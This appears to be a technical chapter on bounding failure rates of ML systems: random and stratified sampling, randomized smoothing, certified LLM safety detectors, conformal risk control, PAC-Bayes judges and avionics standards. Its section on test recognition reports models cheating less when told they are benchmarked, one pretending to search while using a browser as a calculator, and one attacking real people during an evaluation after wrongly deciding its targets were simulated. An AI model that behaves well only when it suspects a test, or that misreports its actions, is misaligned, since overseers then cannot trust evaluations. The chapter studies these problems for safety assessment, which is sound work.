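Random sampling is a slow way to find rare faults. The toy network from the previous sections computes $y = 1.5 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. If we change the constant from 1.5 to 0.999, the output is $0.999 - |x|$, and the property $y > 0$ fails wherever $|x|$ is at least 0.999, which is 0.1% of the inputs. A thousand random samples miss every violation with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, and it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding one.

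A directed search chooses inputs that seem likely to cause a failure. A tester who suspects failures at the ends of the range tries $x = 1$, gets −0.001, and has a counterexample after one test.

The same search can fail on a much worse network. The network $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) - 0.5$, which equals $|x| - 0.5$, violates $y > 0$ on half of all inputs, those between −0.5 and 0.5. Both endpoints give 0.5, so the search finds no violation, while ten random samples would all miss the violation with a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

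This is why a failed attack gives no failure rate. The formula $3/n$ relies on each test being as likely to hit a failure as a real use is. An attacker doesn't choose inputs to match real use, so the chance could be much higher or zero, and a million failed attempts may all have been in the wrong region. A failed attack is still evidence if the same attack usually succeeds on systems with known faults, though the planted counterexamples in the previous section show that strong attacks can miss known faults too. A successful attack doesn't give a rate either, because it shows that a failure exists but not how often users will encounter it.

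OpenAI's data show the difference in practice. Williams and colleagues compared their simulated deployments with a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For extremist content, the challenging prompts produced no unsafe responses from GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, but the rate in actual use rose from 0.1 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5 to 2.0 for GPT-5.1. For sexual content, the unsafe share on challenging prompts fell from 6.6% for GPT-5.1 to 3.9% for GPT-5.2, while the rate in actual use rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

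In 13 cases, a behaviour's rate in use changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Simulated deployment predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. The simulated rates can still be badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, they underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The main cause was that the simulated environment differed from the real one.

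Realistic sampling also misses rare disasters. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest stratified sampling, which tests suspicious regions more heavily and then corrects for the oversampling.

On the network with the 0.999 constant, a tester could draw 30 samples from the outermost 1% of inputs. One in ten inputs there violates the property, so the tester would find a violation with probability 96%. Multiplying this 10% failure rate by the region's 1% share of all inputs gives its contribution to the overall failure rate, 0.1%. The tester still needs ordinary samples from the other 99%, where a clean record is subject to the same $3/n$ limit. Stratified sampling like this therefore helps most when the tester already has a good idea of where the failures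 are.

### When the system can recognise a test

Sampling assumes that a system responds to a test input as it would to the same input in use. A bridge or a simple network cannot do otherwise, but a language model may detect signs of a test and respond differently. If it does, a clean record bounds the failure rate in tests but not in use.

Language models now often consider in their reasoning whether they are being tested. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers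 expected.

A model can consider the possibility without acting on it, so the 96% doesn't show how much the results were distorted. To be cautious, suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and that it suspects 96% of tests and no real uses. Then only 120,000 of three million clean tests carry information about deployment, and the bound rises from one in a million to 25 in a million. If the model suspects every test, the tests provide no bound.

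Evidence on how models respond to knowing they are being tested is mixed. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research described earlier experiments in which covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and less common when they added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, which gives tentative results from November 2026, peralice used one added line to tell the model that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, but for the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

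Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The line in peralice's experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which might explain part of the difference between the two findings.

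Developers could report the size and direction of this effect for each model, but they rarely do. In an internal audit, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts it examined. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether those choices became better or worse. Without that information, a reader can't tell which way to correct the test results.

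Bad behaviour in a test deserves weight even if the model appears to think the situation is simulated. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model concludes about simulation.

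A more direct remedy is to make tests resemble real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own past conversations into tests and real use. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from traditional evaluations, but only 5.1% of those from simulated deployments and 5.4% of the real ones. Tasks that involve tools are harder to disguise, because the simulation must also imitate files, websites and error messages. When the simulator had only basic information, a model comparing real and simulated coding sessions mistook the simulated one for real 12% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code and past tool results, this rose to 49.5%, which is about chance. These results depend on the judging model. GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious features such as exam-style questions, and a more capable model may notice differences that it missed.

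## Probabilistic certificates and what their percentages mean

The zero-failure bound in the previous section is the simplest kind of probabilistic certificate, a guarantee that bounds a probability of failure or that itself holds only with a stated confidence. Other kinds cover networks too large for exact verifiers, including language models. Three quite different guarantees share the name, and "certified at 99%" could describe any of them:

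| Guarantee | Example | Source of the randomness | Failures allowed if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, with a stated confidence | With 99.9% confidence, no change to this image smaller than a given size alters its label | The samples that the certifier draws | None |
| Failure rate under a stated input distribution | With 95% confidence, at most 2% of answers are wrong | The choice of test inputs | 20,000 in a million answers |
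| Rate of harmful outputs for one fixed prompt | With 95% confidence, at most 1% of responses to this prompt are harmful | The model's own choice of words | 10,000 in a million responses to that prompt |

### Confidence and failure probability

The last two rows each contain two percentages. The failure probability describes the system, while the confidence describes the procedure that produced the claim.

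Raising the confidence in a bound on the failure rate takes far fewer extra tests than lowering the bound itself. After $n$ tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is about $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false claim. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes 2.3 times as many tests, while making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many. About 690 tests without a failure are enough to claim with 99.9% confidence that a system fails on at most 1% of its uses, but such a system could still fail 10,000 times in a million uses.

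### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing produces guarantees of the worst-case kind. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any image classifier into a "smoothed" one, which adds random noise to the image many times and returns the label that the original network gives most often. To certify an image, the procedure takes four steps:

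1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The most common label becomes the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound $p$ on the true probability that a noisy copy receives that label. The bound may be wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
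4. If $p$ is above one half, certify the radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse normal function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$ is about 2.

Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.5 and that 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat". The lower bound $p$ is then about 0.897, which corresponds to 1.265 standard deviations, so the certified radius is about 0.63. With 99.9% confidence, the smoothed classifier outputs "cat" for every image within that distance.

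The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 1 allows one pixel value to change by its full range, or 1,000 of them to change by 8 levels out of 255 each. The deterministic certificates described earlier limited the largest change to any single value, so the two kinds of certified accuracy aren't comparable.

A one-dimensional case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose images lie along a line, and the network labels everything left of a boundary "cat" and everything right of it "dog". If 89.7% of an image's noisy copies fall on the left, the boundary must be 1.265 standard deviations of the noise, or 0.63, to the right of the image. Moving the image by less than that leaves more than half of its noisy copies on the "cat" side.

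Cohen and colleagues prove that this is the worst case. Among all networks that give the label with probability $p$ before the change, none is left with a lower probability after a change of length $d$ than

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $d$ is smaller than $R$. They also prove that $p$ alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because some network with the same $p$ fails just beyond $R$.

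The proof assumes nothing about the network's internals, so the method works on networks that were too large for the deterministic verifiers of the time. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a smoothed 50-layer network classified 67% of 500 test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, which needed more noise, accuracy fell to 44% and certified accuracy to 12%. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

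### How the number of samples caps the radius

However many noisy copies agree, sampling can't show that $p$ equals 1. If all $n$ samples agree, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$. This is the zero-failure bound again, with a "failure" being a noisy copy that receives another label. The largest radius that the procedure can certify is therefore $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the caps are:

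| Samples, all in agreement | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

A classifier that gives every image the same label can never change its answer, yet 100,000 samples certify it only to a radius of 1.91. If a specification requires a radius of 2, the classifier's failure to meet it is a false alarm that retraining can't remove. Raising the noise level $\sigma$ would raise this maximum radius in proportion, but noise also hides the image, which lowers accuracy.

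With smoothing, too, a safety case can usually get very high confidence in a certificate by accepting a slightly smaller radius. With 100,000 samples in agreement, reducing the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a billion shrinks the radius only from 1.91 to 1.77.

### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, not the original network. The original network might change its answer after a tiny alteration to the image, or mislabel the unaltered image, while the vote remains correct. If a company certifies the smoothed classifier but ships the original network because it runs faster, the certificate doesn't cover its product.

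Nobody can compute the smoothed classifier's exact vote, so the deployed system has to estimate it from samples and abstain when the result is too close. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images when it used 100 copies per image, and on 1% when it used 10,000. They also note that an attacker can force frequent abstentions by moving images to just inside the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied. The certificate doesn't rule this out, which matters for a system that can't safely abstain.

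### Smoothing a safety detector for language models

For text, a certifier can add noise by randomly masking or replacing tokens. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies this to safety detectors, which are language models instructed to label a user's request "safe" or "unsafe". Another model repairs the noisy text before the detector labels it. The smoothed detector's score is the probability that a noisy copy is labelled "unsafe" after repair, and it flags any request whose score reaches a threshold. A certificate gives the number of tokens an attacker can substitute in a harmful request while the smoothed detector still flags it.

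The calculation is simple when the noise masks each token with probability $\beta$. Suppose an attacker changes $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$ the noise masks all of them, and the noisy copy looks just as it would have without the attack. In the worst case, the detector answers "safe" for every other copy. If the original score was at least $p$, the score after the attack is at least

$$p - (1 - \beta^d)$$

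If $\beta = 0.1$ and all of a million noisy copies are classified as "unsafe", then $p$ is at least 0.9999954 with 99% confidence. The guaranteed score is then about 0.000095 after four substitutions and about 0.000005 after five. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, so the certified radius is four tokens.

With this threshold, the detector flags a request if even one in 22,000 noisy copies looks unsafe. The certificates depend heavily on that choice. For three detectors with masking noise, the average radius was:

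| Threshold | Average certified radius, in tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0 |

The radius falls to zero at a threshold of 0.1 because a single substitution lowers the guaranteed score to just under 0.1. With a low threshold, the detector will also flag harmless requests that occasionally look unsafe under noise. Chen and colleagues calibrated the threshold on harmless prompts from a public benchmark, but they acknowledge that this gives no independent estimate of the false-alarm rate in use. Running the detector would also take a lot of computation, since a request whose score is exactly at the threshold would need about 65,000 noisy copies for a 95% chance of seeing one "unsafe" verdict.

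The main experiment drew a million samples for each of 50 harmful requests. Computing the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 graphics processors. With random replacement instead of masking, the average radius was 2.02 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most of the sampling may have been unnecessary. When the researchers recalculated the averages in the table's first row as if they had drawn only 100,000 samples per request, the result was still 1.64, and with 10,000 it was 1.39.

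A radius much larger than two tokens might make little sense, because replacing two or three words is often enough to make a short harmful request harmless, and a detector that still flagged it would be raising a false alarm. The researchers estimated by hand how many tokens could change without any chance of removing the harmful meaning, and the average was 2.12.

In a separate test against attackers who add text to the end of a request, a detector based on Llama-3-8B had an average radius of 6.41 tokens. The radius counts substitutions within a padded region of fixed length, not the length of text an attacker may append. None of the certificates covers inserted or deleted tokens, and none limits what the language model behind the detector will write.

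### Fifty certificates at 99% confidence

Chen and colleagues make clear that their 99% applies to each request separately, so it does not give 99% confidence that all 50 certificates are correct. Each certificate has up to a 1% chance of being false, so the expected number of false certificates is up to 0.5. If the errors are independent and each has a probability of exactly 1%, the probability that all 50 certificates are correct is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. Statisticians call this the multiplicity problem.

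The true figure is probably better than 61%. An overestimate of $p$ produces a false certificate only if the detector is close to the worst case the formula allows for, and real detectors may not be. But no one can count on this without more evidence.

A simple correction is to divide the permitted error among the certificates. If each of the 50 has an error rate of 0.02% instead of 1%, the chance that any is false is at most 1%, whether or not the errors are independent. When all samples agree, this requires 1.85 times as many samples for the same $p$. Sometimes the correction leaves the certified radius unchanged. In the masking example above, it lowers the guaranteed score after four substitutions from 0.000095 to 0.000091, which is still above the threshold, so the radius remains four tokens.

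A safety case needs the correction if it claims that every certificate holds, as in "The detector will keep flagging every one of these 50 requests." It doesn't need the correction if it reports an average or a percentage, because one false certificate barely changes those. For example, the ImageNet results cover 500 images with an error rate of 0.1% each, so the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy.

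Rerunning a failed certification with new noise until it succeeds causes the same problem as releasing whichever of many candidates happens to pass its tests. A safety case should therefore report the number of attempts as well as the successes.

### Bounds for one fixed prompt

A language model that samples its words at random may refuse a harmful request many times and then comply. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the probability of a harmful response to one exact prompt, with the model and its sampling settings held fixed.

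One way to bound this probability is to sample responses and compute a confidence interval. If no response is harmful, the interval starts at zero and its upper end depends only on the number of samples. A new way uses the fact that a language model assigns a known probability to each possible next token. The possible responses form a tree, and the probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it. If the model has a 0.001 probability of starting with a certain word and a 0.5 probability of then continuing harmfully, that branch adds 0.0005 to the total. A search program looks for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on the true probability with certainty, rather than with 95% confidence, however much of the tree is unexplored.

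The researchers gave both methods a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for a few dozen sampled responses at most in these three cases:

| Model and request | Lower bound from the search | Upper bound from sampling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, how to rob a bank | 1.3 in a million | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 4.3 in 100 million | 9.2% |
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 3 in 100 trillion | 28.4% |

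An upper bound can support a claim that harm is rare, but the upper bounds here are far too high to be useful. The lower bound can only refute such a claim. For the bank-robbery prompt, it rules out a harm rate of one in a million or less, and it implies that someone who sent the prompt 750,000 times would have at least a 63% chance of getting a harmful response. A very small lower bound doesn't show that harm is rare, because the search may have missed more likely branches.

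Neither bound applies to other prompts, even those that differ by a single word. The results also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. At a temperature of 0.2, the lower bound for the bank-robbery prompt was about a thousandth of the figure in the table.

### Conformal risk control and forced abstentions

Deployed models face many different inputs, so a developer may care more about the overall error rate. Conformal risk control lets a model withhold its less reliable answers. The developer gives each answer a confidence score, checks a set of calibration examples against the correct answers, and chooses a cutoff for the score. In the version that Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tests, the guarantee is that, with 90% confidence, the average error among the answers above the cutoff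 is no more than a target $\alpha$. (In this method $\alpha$ is an error rate, not the chance of a false certificate.)

If the model's ordinary error rate $\mu$ is above the target, it has to abstain on some inputs. Suppose it answers a share $s$ of them. The answers contribute at most $\alpha s$ to the overall error, and the withheld answers contribute at most $1-s$, even if all of them are wrong. So $\mu \le \alpha s + (1-s)$, which rearranges to

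$$\text{share of abstentions} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

Kotte gives the example of extracting names from news reports with a target error of 10%. A model with 72 billion parameters has an ordinary error of 24%, so it must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. A model with 3 billion parameters has an error of 42% and must abstain on at least 35.6%. These minimums assume a perfect score, with which the model withholds only answers that are entirely wrong. With real scores, the model also withholds some good answers (false alarms).

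In practice, certification often cannot be obtained. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, using six models and eight datasets. The method certified 51, 72 or 80 of them, depending on the statistical bound. In the main run, none of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the test data.

The guarantee is about the average error rate, which can hide a group of users for whom the model does badly. If the error rate is 5% on 90% of inputs and 55% on the other 10%, the average is 10%.

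A bound on error frequency also treats all errors alike. In *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) report that their method answered 77% of questions with an error rate of 2%, and state that the method controls how often errors occur, not how severe they are. In one of their tests, GPT-4 recommended an ulcer drug as a treatment for lung cancer, which such a bound counts the same as a wrong date.

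Another reason for caution about the 2% is that the published calibration procedure sets its cutoff using only the probabilities that the model and a simpler baseline assign to the text. The formula includes neither the target error rate nor any record of which answers were correct, so it is hard to see how the cutoff could guarantee an error rate. It is safer to read the 2% as a measurement on eight datasets. The method also assumes that these probabilities follow a certain statistical pattern, and this assumption failed a check for about 15% of the combinations of dataset and model. Akter and colleagues widened the bounds in those cases.

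### PAC-Bayes bounds for model judges

Many developers use a second language model to judge whether outputs are harmful. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds how often such judges are wrong. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the error rate.

Their method certifies a judge on the same examples that trained it. This normally gives a misleadingly low error rate, because a large model can memorise its training data. But if a short description is enough to specify everything the judge learned, it can't have memorised much. The researchers leave an existing judge unchanged and train only a small add-on called an adaptor, which they compress to as few bits as possible.

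A simpler and looser bound than theirs shows the effect. With $k$ bits one can describe at most $2^k$ adaptors, so dividing the permitted error $\delta$ among all of them, as with the 50 certificates, gives

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. The last term depends on the size of the adaptor and the number of examples $n$:

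| Adaptor size | Training examples | Added to the training error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 300,567 | 1 percentage point |
| 80 bits | 792 | 19 percentage points |
| 800,000 bits | 300,567 | 96 percentage points |

Lamb and colleagues tested five judges on four benchmarks. On the largest benchmark, BeaverTails, the certified upper bound on the error rate of the most compact adaptors ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the judge. Standard adaptors, which take at least 800,000 bits, had an uninformative bound of 100%.

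The standard adaptors were nevertheless more accurate, with test error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower. As with robustness certification, choosing the system with the best certificate would mean choosing the one that makes more mistakes. When data are plentiful, a held-out test set is an easy alternative. Setting aside 10,000 of the 300,567 examples would give a bound about 1.2 points above the measured error, for an adaptor of any size. As Lamb and colleagues argue, the case for the PAC-Bayes method is strongest when labelled examples are too scarce to set any aside.

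### When the judge mislabels harm

A certificate for harmful outputs can be no more reliable than the judge's definition of harm. In three of their four experiments, Nazeri and colleagues used a list of forbidden words as the judge, so the lower bounds, though mathematically sound, apply to the probability that a response contains a listed word. One response to the Wi-Fi request warned that hacking is illegal and then named Scapy, a general-purpose tool for handling network traffic. It counted as harmful because "Scapy" was on the list. A refusal that mentioned Scapy would also have counted as harmful, while detailed instructions that avoided the listed words would not have.

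A certified judge doesn't solve the problem. Every harmful output that the judge fails to flag is one of its errors, so

$$\text{rate of harm} \;\le\; \text{rate of flagged outputs} + \text{judge's error rate}$$

Suppose a judge flags none of 3,000 sampled outputs, which bounds the rate of flagged outputs at 0.1%. If the judge's certified error rate is 16.9%, adding the two bounds the rate of harmful outputs at 17%. Each of the two inputs holds with 95% confidence, so the result holds with only 90%.

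The overall error rate is a poor measure of a judge when harm is rare. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that calls everything safe has an error rate of 0.1% and misses every harmful output. Developers need a separate estimate of how many harmful outputs the judge misses, so they can widen the bound as they would for any imperfect grader. That estimate requires harmful examples similar to those the system would produce, which may be hard to find.

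Lamb and colleagues also assume that annotators correctly label the examples used to train and test the judge. If the annotators share a blind spot, the certificate bounds only how often the judge disagrees with them.

### When the inputs change

A bound on the failure rate applies to the distribution that supplied the test inputs. If every kind of input becomes at most $k$ times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate rises by at most a factor of $k$, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.5% when $k$ is 5. The bound doesn't limit failures on kinds of input that never appeared in testing. If these make up 5% of traffic, they could all fail, so a bound of 1% on the rest allows an overall failure rate of almost 6%.

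Kotte tested such shifts by calibrating the cutoff on one dataset and using it on another, for example from one set of trivia questions to another. The error rate among the answers given exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. A common remedy, which adjusts the cutoff as errors come in, also failed in 14. A stricter monitor that withheld answers until it had enough evidence exceeded the target in none, but it had to receive the correct answer for every input, including those on which the model had abstained. Kotte proves that without this information, no method that ever answers can guarantee the target under arbitrary shifts. Many deployments lack this information because nobody checks the answers the model withholds.

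A smoothing certificate is less sensitive to shifts because it concerns one input and its surroundings rather than an average. It remains valid however rare that input becomes, and a system can compute a new certificate for each input that arrives if it can draw enough samples. A shift can still change the certified accuracy, since the network may be less consistent under noise on unfamiliar inputs.

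Retraining the model invalidates a smoothing certificate, just as it restarts the count in a test campaign. Even changing the sampling temperature invalidates the bounds on a language model's outputs.

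## How avionics certification treats unsound tools and false alarms

Aviation regulators set numerical failure targets for aircraft systems but assign no failure rate to software. They grade software by the harm an error could cause and require more checking at higher grades. A formal tool can replace part of this checking only if it is sound. It may raise any number of false alarms, but the developer has to investigate them all.

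### How DO-178C grades software

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards organisation, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to show that software meets their rules.

Early in a project, engineers assess what would happen to the aircraft if the software went wrong. The worst outcome determines the software's level:

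| Level | Worst effect of an error | Target for each such failure condition, per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
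| E | None | None | 0 |

An objective is something the developer has to demonstrate, for example that the code complies with its requirements. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives also require independence, which means that someone other than the author must check the work.

The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Suppose a program opens a valve if

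$$A \text{ and } (B \text{ or } C)$$

At level C, the tests must run every statement, and a single test that opens the valve does this. Level B also requires a test in which the valve stays closed. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, a criterion known as modified condition/decision coverage. That takes four tests:

| A | B | C | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
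| True | True | False | Opens |
| False | True | False | Stays closed |
| True | False | False | Stays closed |
| True | False | True | Opens |

These tests use only four of the eight combinations. If the valve should open when A and *exactly one* of B and C hold, the program is wrong when all three are true, yet it passes all four tests. DO-178C requires teams to derive tests from the requirements, so a careful team would probably test that case. But full coverage doesn't guarantee that the case is tested, so testing is unsound even at level A.

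### Why software has no failure rate

The target of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation in the regulators' guidance. Historically, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total among them:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

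The target therefore applies to each failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, and not to the aircraft as a whole.

Engineers can calculate whether hardware meets this target because parts wear out at rates they can measure. If a pump and its independent backup each fail once in 50,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 2.5 billion hours.

Software fails whenever its inputs trigger a fault in the design, not because it wears out, so two computers running the same program will both fail on the same inputs. Engineers can't measure the failure rate directly because that would take billions of hours of testing. DO-178C therefore states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for it. The safety assessment uses failure rates for the hardware and a level for the software.

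The table lists level A beside a rate of less than one failure in a billion hours because both the levels and the rates become stricter as the harm increases. But nobody has derived the 71 objectives from that rate, so "level A" does not mean "fails less than once in a billion hours". This approach avoids inventing a figure that no one could check. However, a regulator can't calculate how much safety is lost if a developer replaces one kind of checking with another, so the regulator needs some other rule for deciding which replacements to accept.

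### The soundness rule in DO-333

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, covers formal methods. The version before DO-178C mentioned them as an alternative but gave no guidance on using them. Miné and Delmas (2015), in *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis*, explain that DO-333 makes soundness the key criterion. The applicant must justify that the method never asserts that a property is true when it may not be.

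DO-333 has no matching rule for completeness. An analysis that fails to prove many true properties is still acceptable, but the developer has to show in some other way that those properties hold.

An applicant can use formal analysis in place of some source code reviews and some tests of the executable code that runs on the aircraft. Miné and Delmas list arithmetic overflow, array bounds violations and incorrect handling of missing or corrupted data among the problems that such an analysis can address.

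The rule concerns only the method, and tool qualification addresses bugs in the tool. If the tool analysed the source code, the applicant must also show that the compiler preserved the property in the executable code.

Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, saw no reasonable way to be confident that a compiler preserves a program's meaning in every case. The process Moy describes for SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, uses tests instead. Developers write contracts that state what each function must do, and a tool proves that the source code satisfies them. They then run the integration tests with the contracts switched on, so that a compiler error would probably violate one of them. Finally, they repeat the tests with the contracts switched off and compare the outputs.

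A sound proof about the source code thus depends on unsound tests for evidence that it also holds for the executable code on the aircraft. In 2015, Airbus was experimenting with a stronger form of evidence. Miné and Delmas describe its trials of CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof that the executable code behaves like the source.

### Why bug finders earn no credit

Many companies sell tools that search source code for errors such as division by zero. These tools make simplifying assumptions to save time and avoid false alarms. For example, a tool might examine only the first three passes through a loop, so it would miss a write past the end of a ten-element array on the eleventh pass.

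A clean report from such a tool doesn't show that the program is free of errors, so it can't satisfy the DO-333 rule. Miné and Delmas conclude that bug finders are useful for debugging but not for verification.

Testing is also unsound, yet DO-178C relies on it heavily. But tests run the actual executable code, so they can catch errors the compiler introduced. The developer must also link the tests to requirements and measure which parts of the code they exercised, so a reviewer can see at least some of what was not tested. A bug finder's assumptions are often implicit, and a clean report doesn't show where they were wrong.

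The rule discards some evidence, since a clean report from a good bug finder should raise confidence a little. But certification credit means permission to skip or automate a required activity, and a small increase in confidence doesn't justify that. The loss is modest because developers can still use bug finders to remove errors with little effort before the formal checks begin.

### How DO-330 limits trust in the tool

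DO-330 sets out how to qualify a tool. DO-178C requires qualification when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The strictness depends on what the tool does and on the level of the software, with 1 as the strictest grade:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software and could insert an error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
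| Checks the software, and its results also justify skipping other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Checks the software and could miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For a tool that checks software, the grade in the table depends only on missed violations. False alarms don't affect it because they waste time but can't put an error on the aircraft.

The middle row covers results that the developer uses for more than one purpose. Suppose an analyser proves that a program never divides by zero. Using this proof only to replace a manual review for that error falls under the bottom row. If the developer also deletes the code that guards against division by zero, the middle row applies, and a false proof does more damage because the protection is gone too. Airbus hopes to remove such code because it slows the program down.

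Qualification at grade 5 treats the tool largely as a black box. The user writes down what the tool must do and then shows, mostly by testing, that it does so in the environment where the team will use it. The evidence that the tool's implementation is sound is therefore itself unsound, because tests can miss bugs. For example, a test suite in which the window size and step were always equal would have missed the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA.

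Reviewers partly compensate by limiting what the qualification covers. It applies to a stated version, configuration and use of the tool, so a developer who upgrades the tool has to assess whether the old evidence still applies. Qualification also can't make an unsound method sound. Tests might confirm that a bug finder works as designed, but it was not designed to find every error.

### Astrée at Airbus

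Astrée is a static analyser for proving that a C program has no run-time errors, such as division by zero or numbers too large to store. It uses abstract interpretation, which over-approximates the values that each variable can take, so it is sound but incomplete. It raises an alarm wherever it can't rule out an error.

Delmas and Souyris (2007) describe how Airbus applied the Astrée analyzer to a control program with about 200,000 lines of code and over 10,000 global variables. Each analysis took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

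Many of the alarms came from a function called SYNC. The program's main loop can run up to 3.6 million times, so Astrée doesn't analyze every pass separately. When a variable's range keeps growing, Astrée widens it, replacing it with a much larger range that is sure to contain all later values. It was doing this too often in SYNC. For an input between about −5,000 and 6,700, Astrée computed an output range of −1 million to 1.4 million, and after a second call to SYNC the range covered every number the computer could store. The Airbus engineers couldn't fix this themselves, so Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often, which left 327 alarms.

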